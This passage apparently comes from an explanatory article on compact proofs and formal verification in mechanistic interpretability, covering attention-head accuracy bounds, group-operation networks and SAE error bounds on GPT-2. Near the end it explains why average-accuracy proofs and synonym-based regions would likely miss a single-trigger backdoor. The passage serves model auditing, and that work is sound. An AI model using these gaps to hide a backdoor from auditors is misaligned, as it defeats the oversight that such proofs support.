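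The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. Understanding this structure makes shorter proofs possible. One proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers, because if the model is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind, it must also be right on the full input they came from. An even shorter proof also uses the fact that smaller numbers receive less attention. It assumes the worst case for numbers well below the largest instead of checking each one separately.

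| Method of proof | Computing operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is incomplete. For each part of the model that the explanation leaves out, the proof has to use the values that would most reduce the model's accuracy, and these worst cases add up. For example, a hundred unexplained parts could each shift a result by 1 in either direction. If the directions were random, the total shift would typically be about 10. Without an explanation of why the shifts don't all go the same way, the proof has to allow for a total of 100.

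Working with a single attention head, Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of assuming the worst, but an auditor who did this would no longer have a guarantee.

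These proofs cover every input but guarantee only average accuracy. A model that is at least 95.3 per cent accurate could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a backdoor with a single trigger affects only one. To rule out such a backdoor, an auditor would have to prove a property that holds for every input, such as that the model never produces a particular harmful output.

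Compact proofs may currently be more useful for testing explanations than for certifying safety. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to assess any causal explanation of a model by how tight a guarantee it supports and how little computation the proof needs. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both explanations were partly right.

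*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined small networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, as in clock arithmetic. Its explanation of how the networks work led to useful accuracy guarantees for a large fraction of them. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the explanation. A failed proof can therefore alert an auditor to a mechanism they have misunderstood, which a merely plausible explanation would not do.

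### Guarantees for larger models

Researchers can prove properties of larger networks if they consider only a small region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far SAEs and transcoders can depart from the language models they are meant to explain.

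One method starts with a sentence and covers the variations made by replacing its words with synonyms. There are too many combinations to check one by one, so the method encloses the resulting activations in a continuous region. A verification program then finds a number δ such that no activation in that region differs from its reconstruction by more than δ.

For an SAE on an early layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that the difference stays below 1. This bound is not very reassuring, because rewording can shift the model's own activations by a similar amount. The error was larger in later layers. Retraining an SAE on a middle layer to withstand the worst cases reduced its guaranteed limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, of the 20 strongest latents for a sentence, they could guarantee that two or three would remain among the strongest after synonym changes, but not the rest. Part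 of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases when they replaced a single word.

These proofs apply to one layer at a time. To link them into a guarantee for a whole model, Ladner and Althoff would need larger regions, about five times as large for the middle layer of GPT-2. Each region surrounds an ordinary sentence and its synonyms, so an unrelated secret phrase that triggers a backdoor would probably lie outside all of them.
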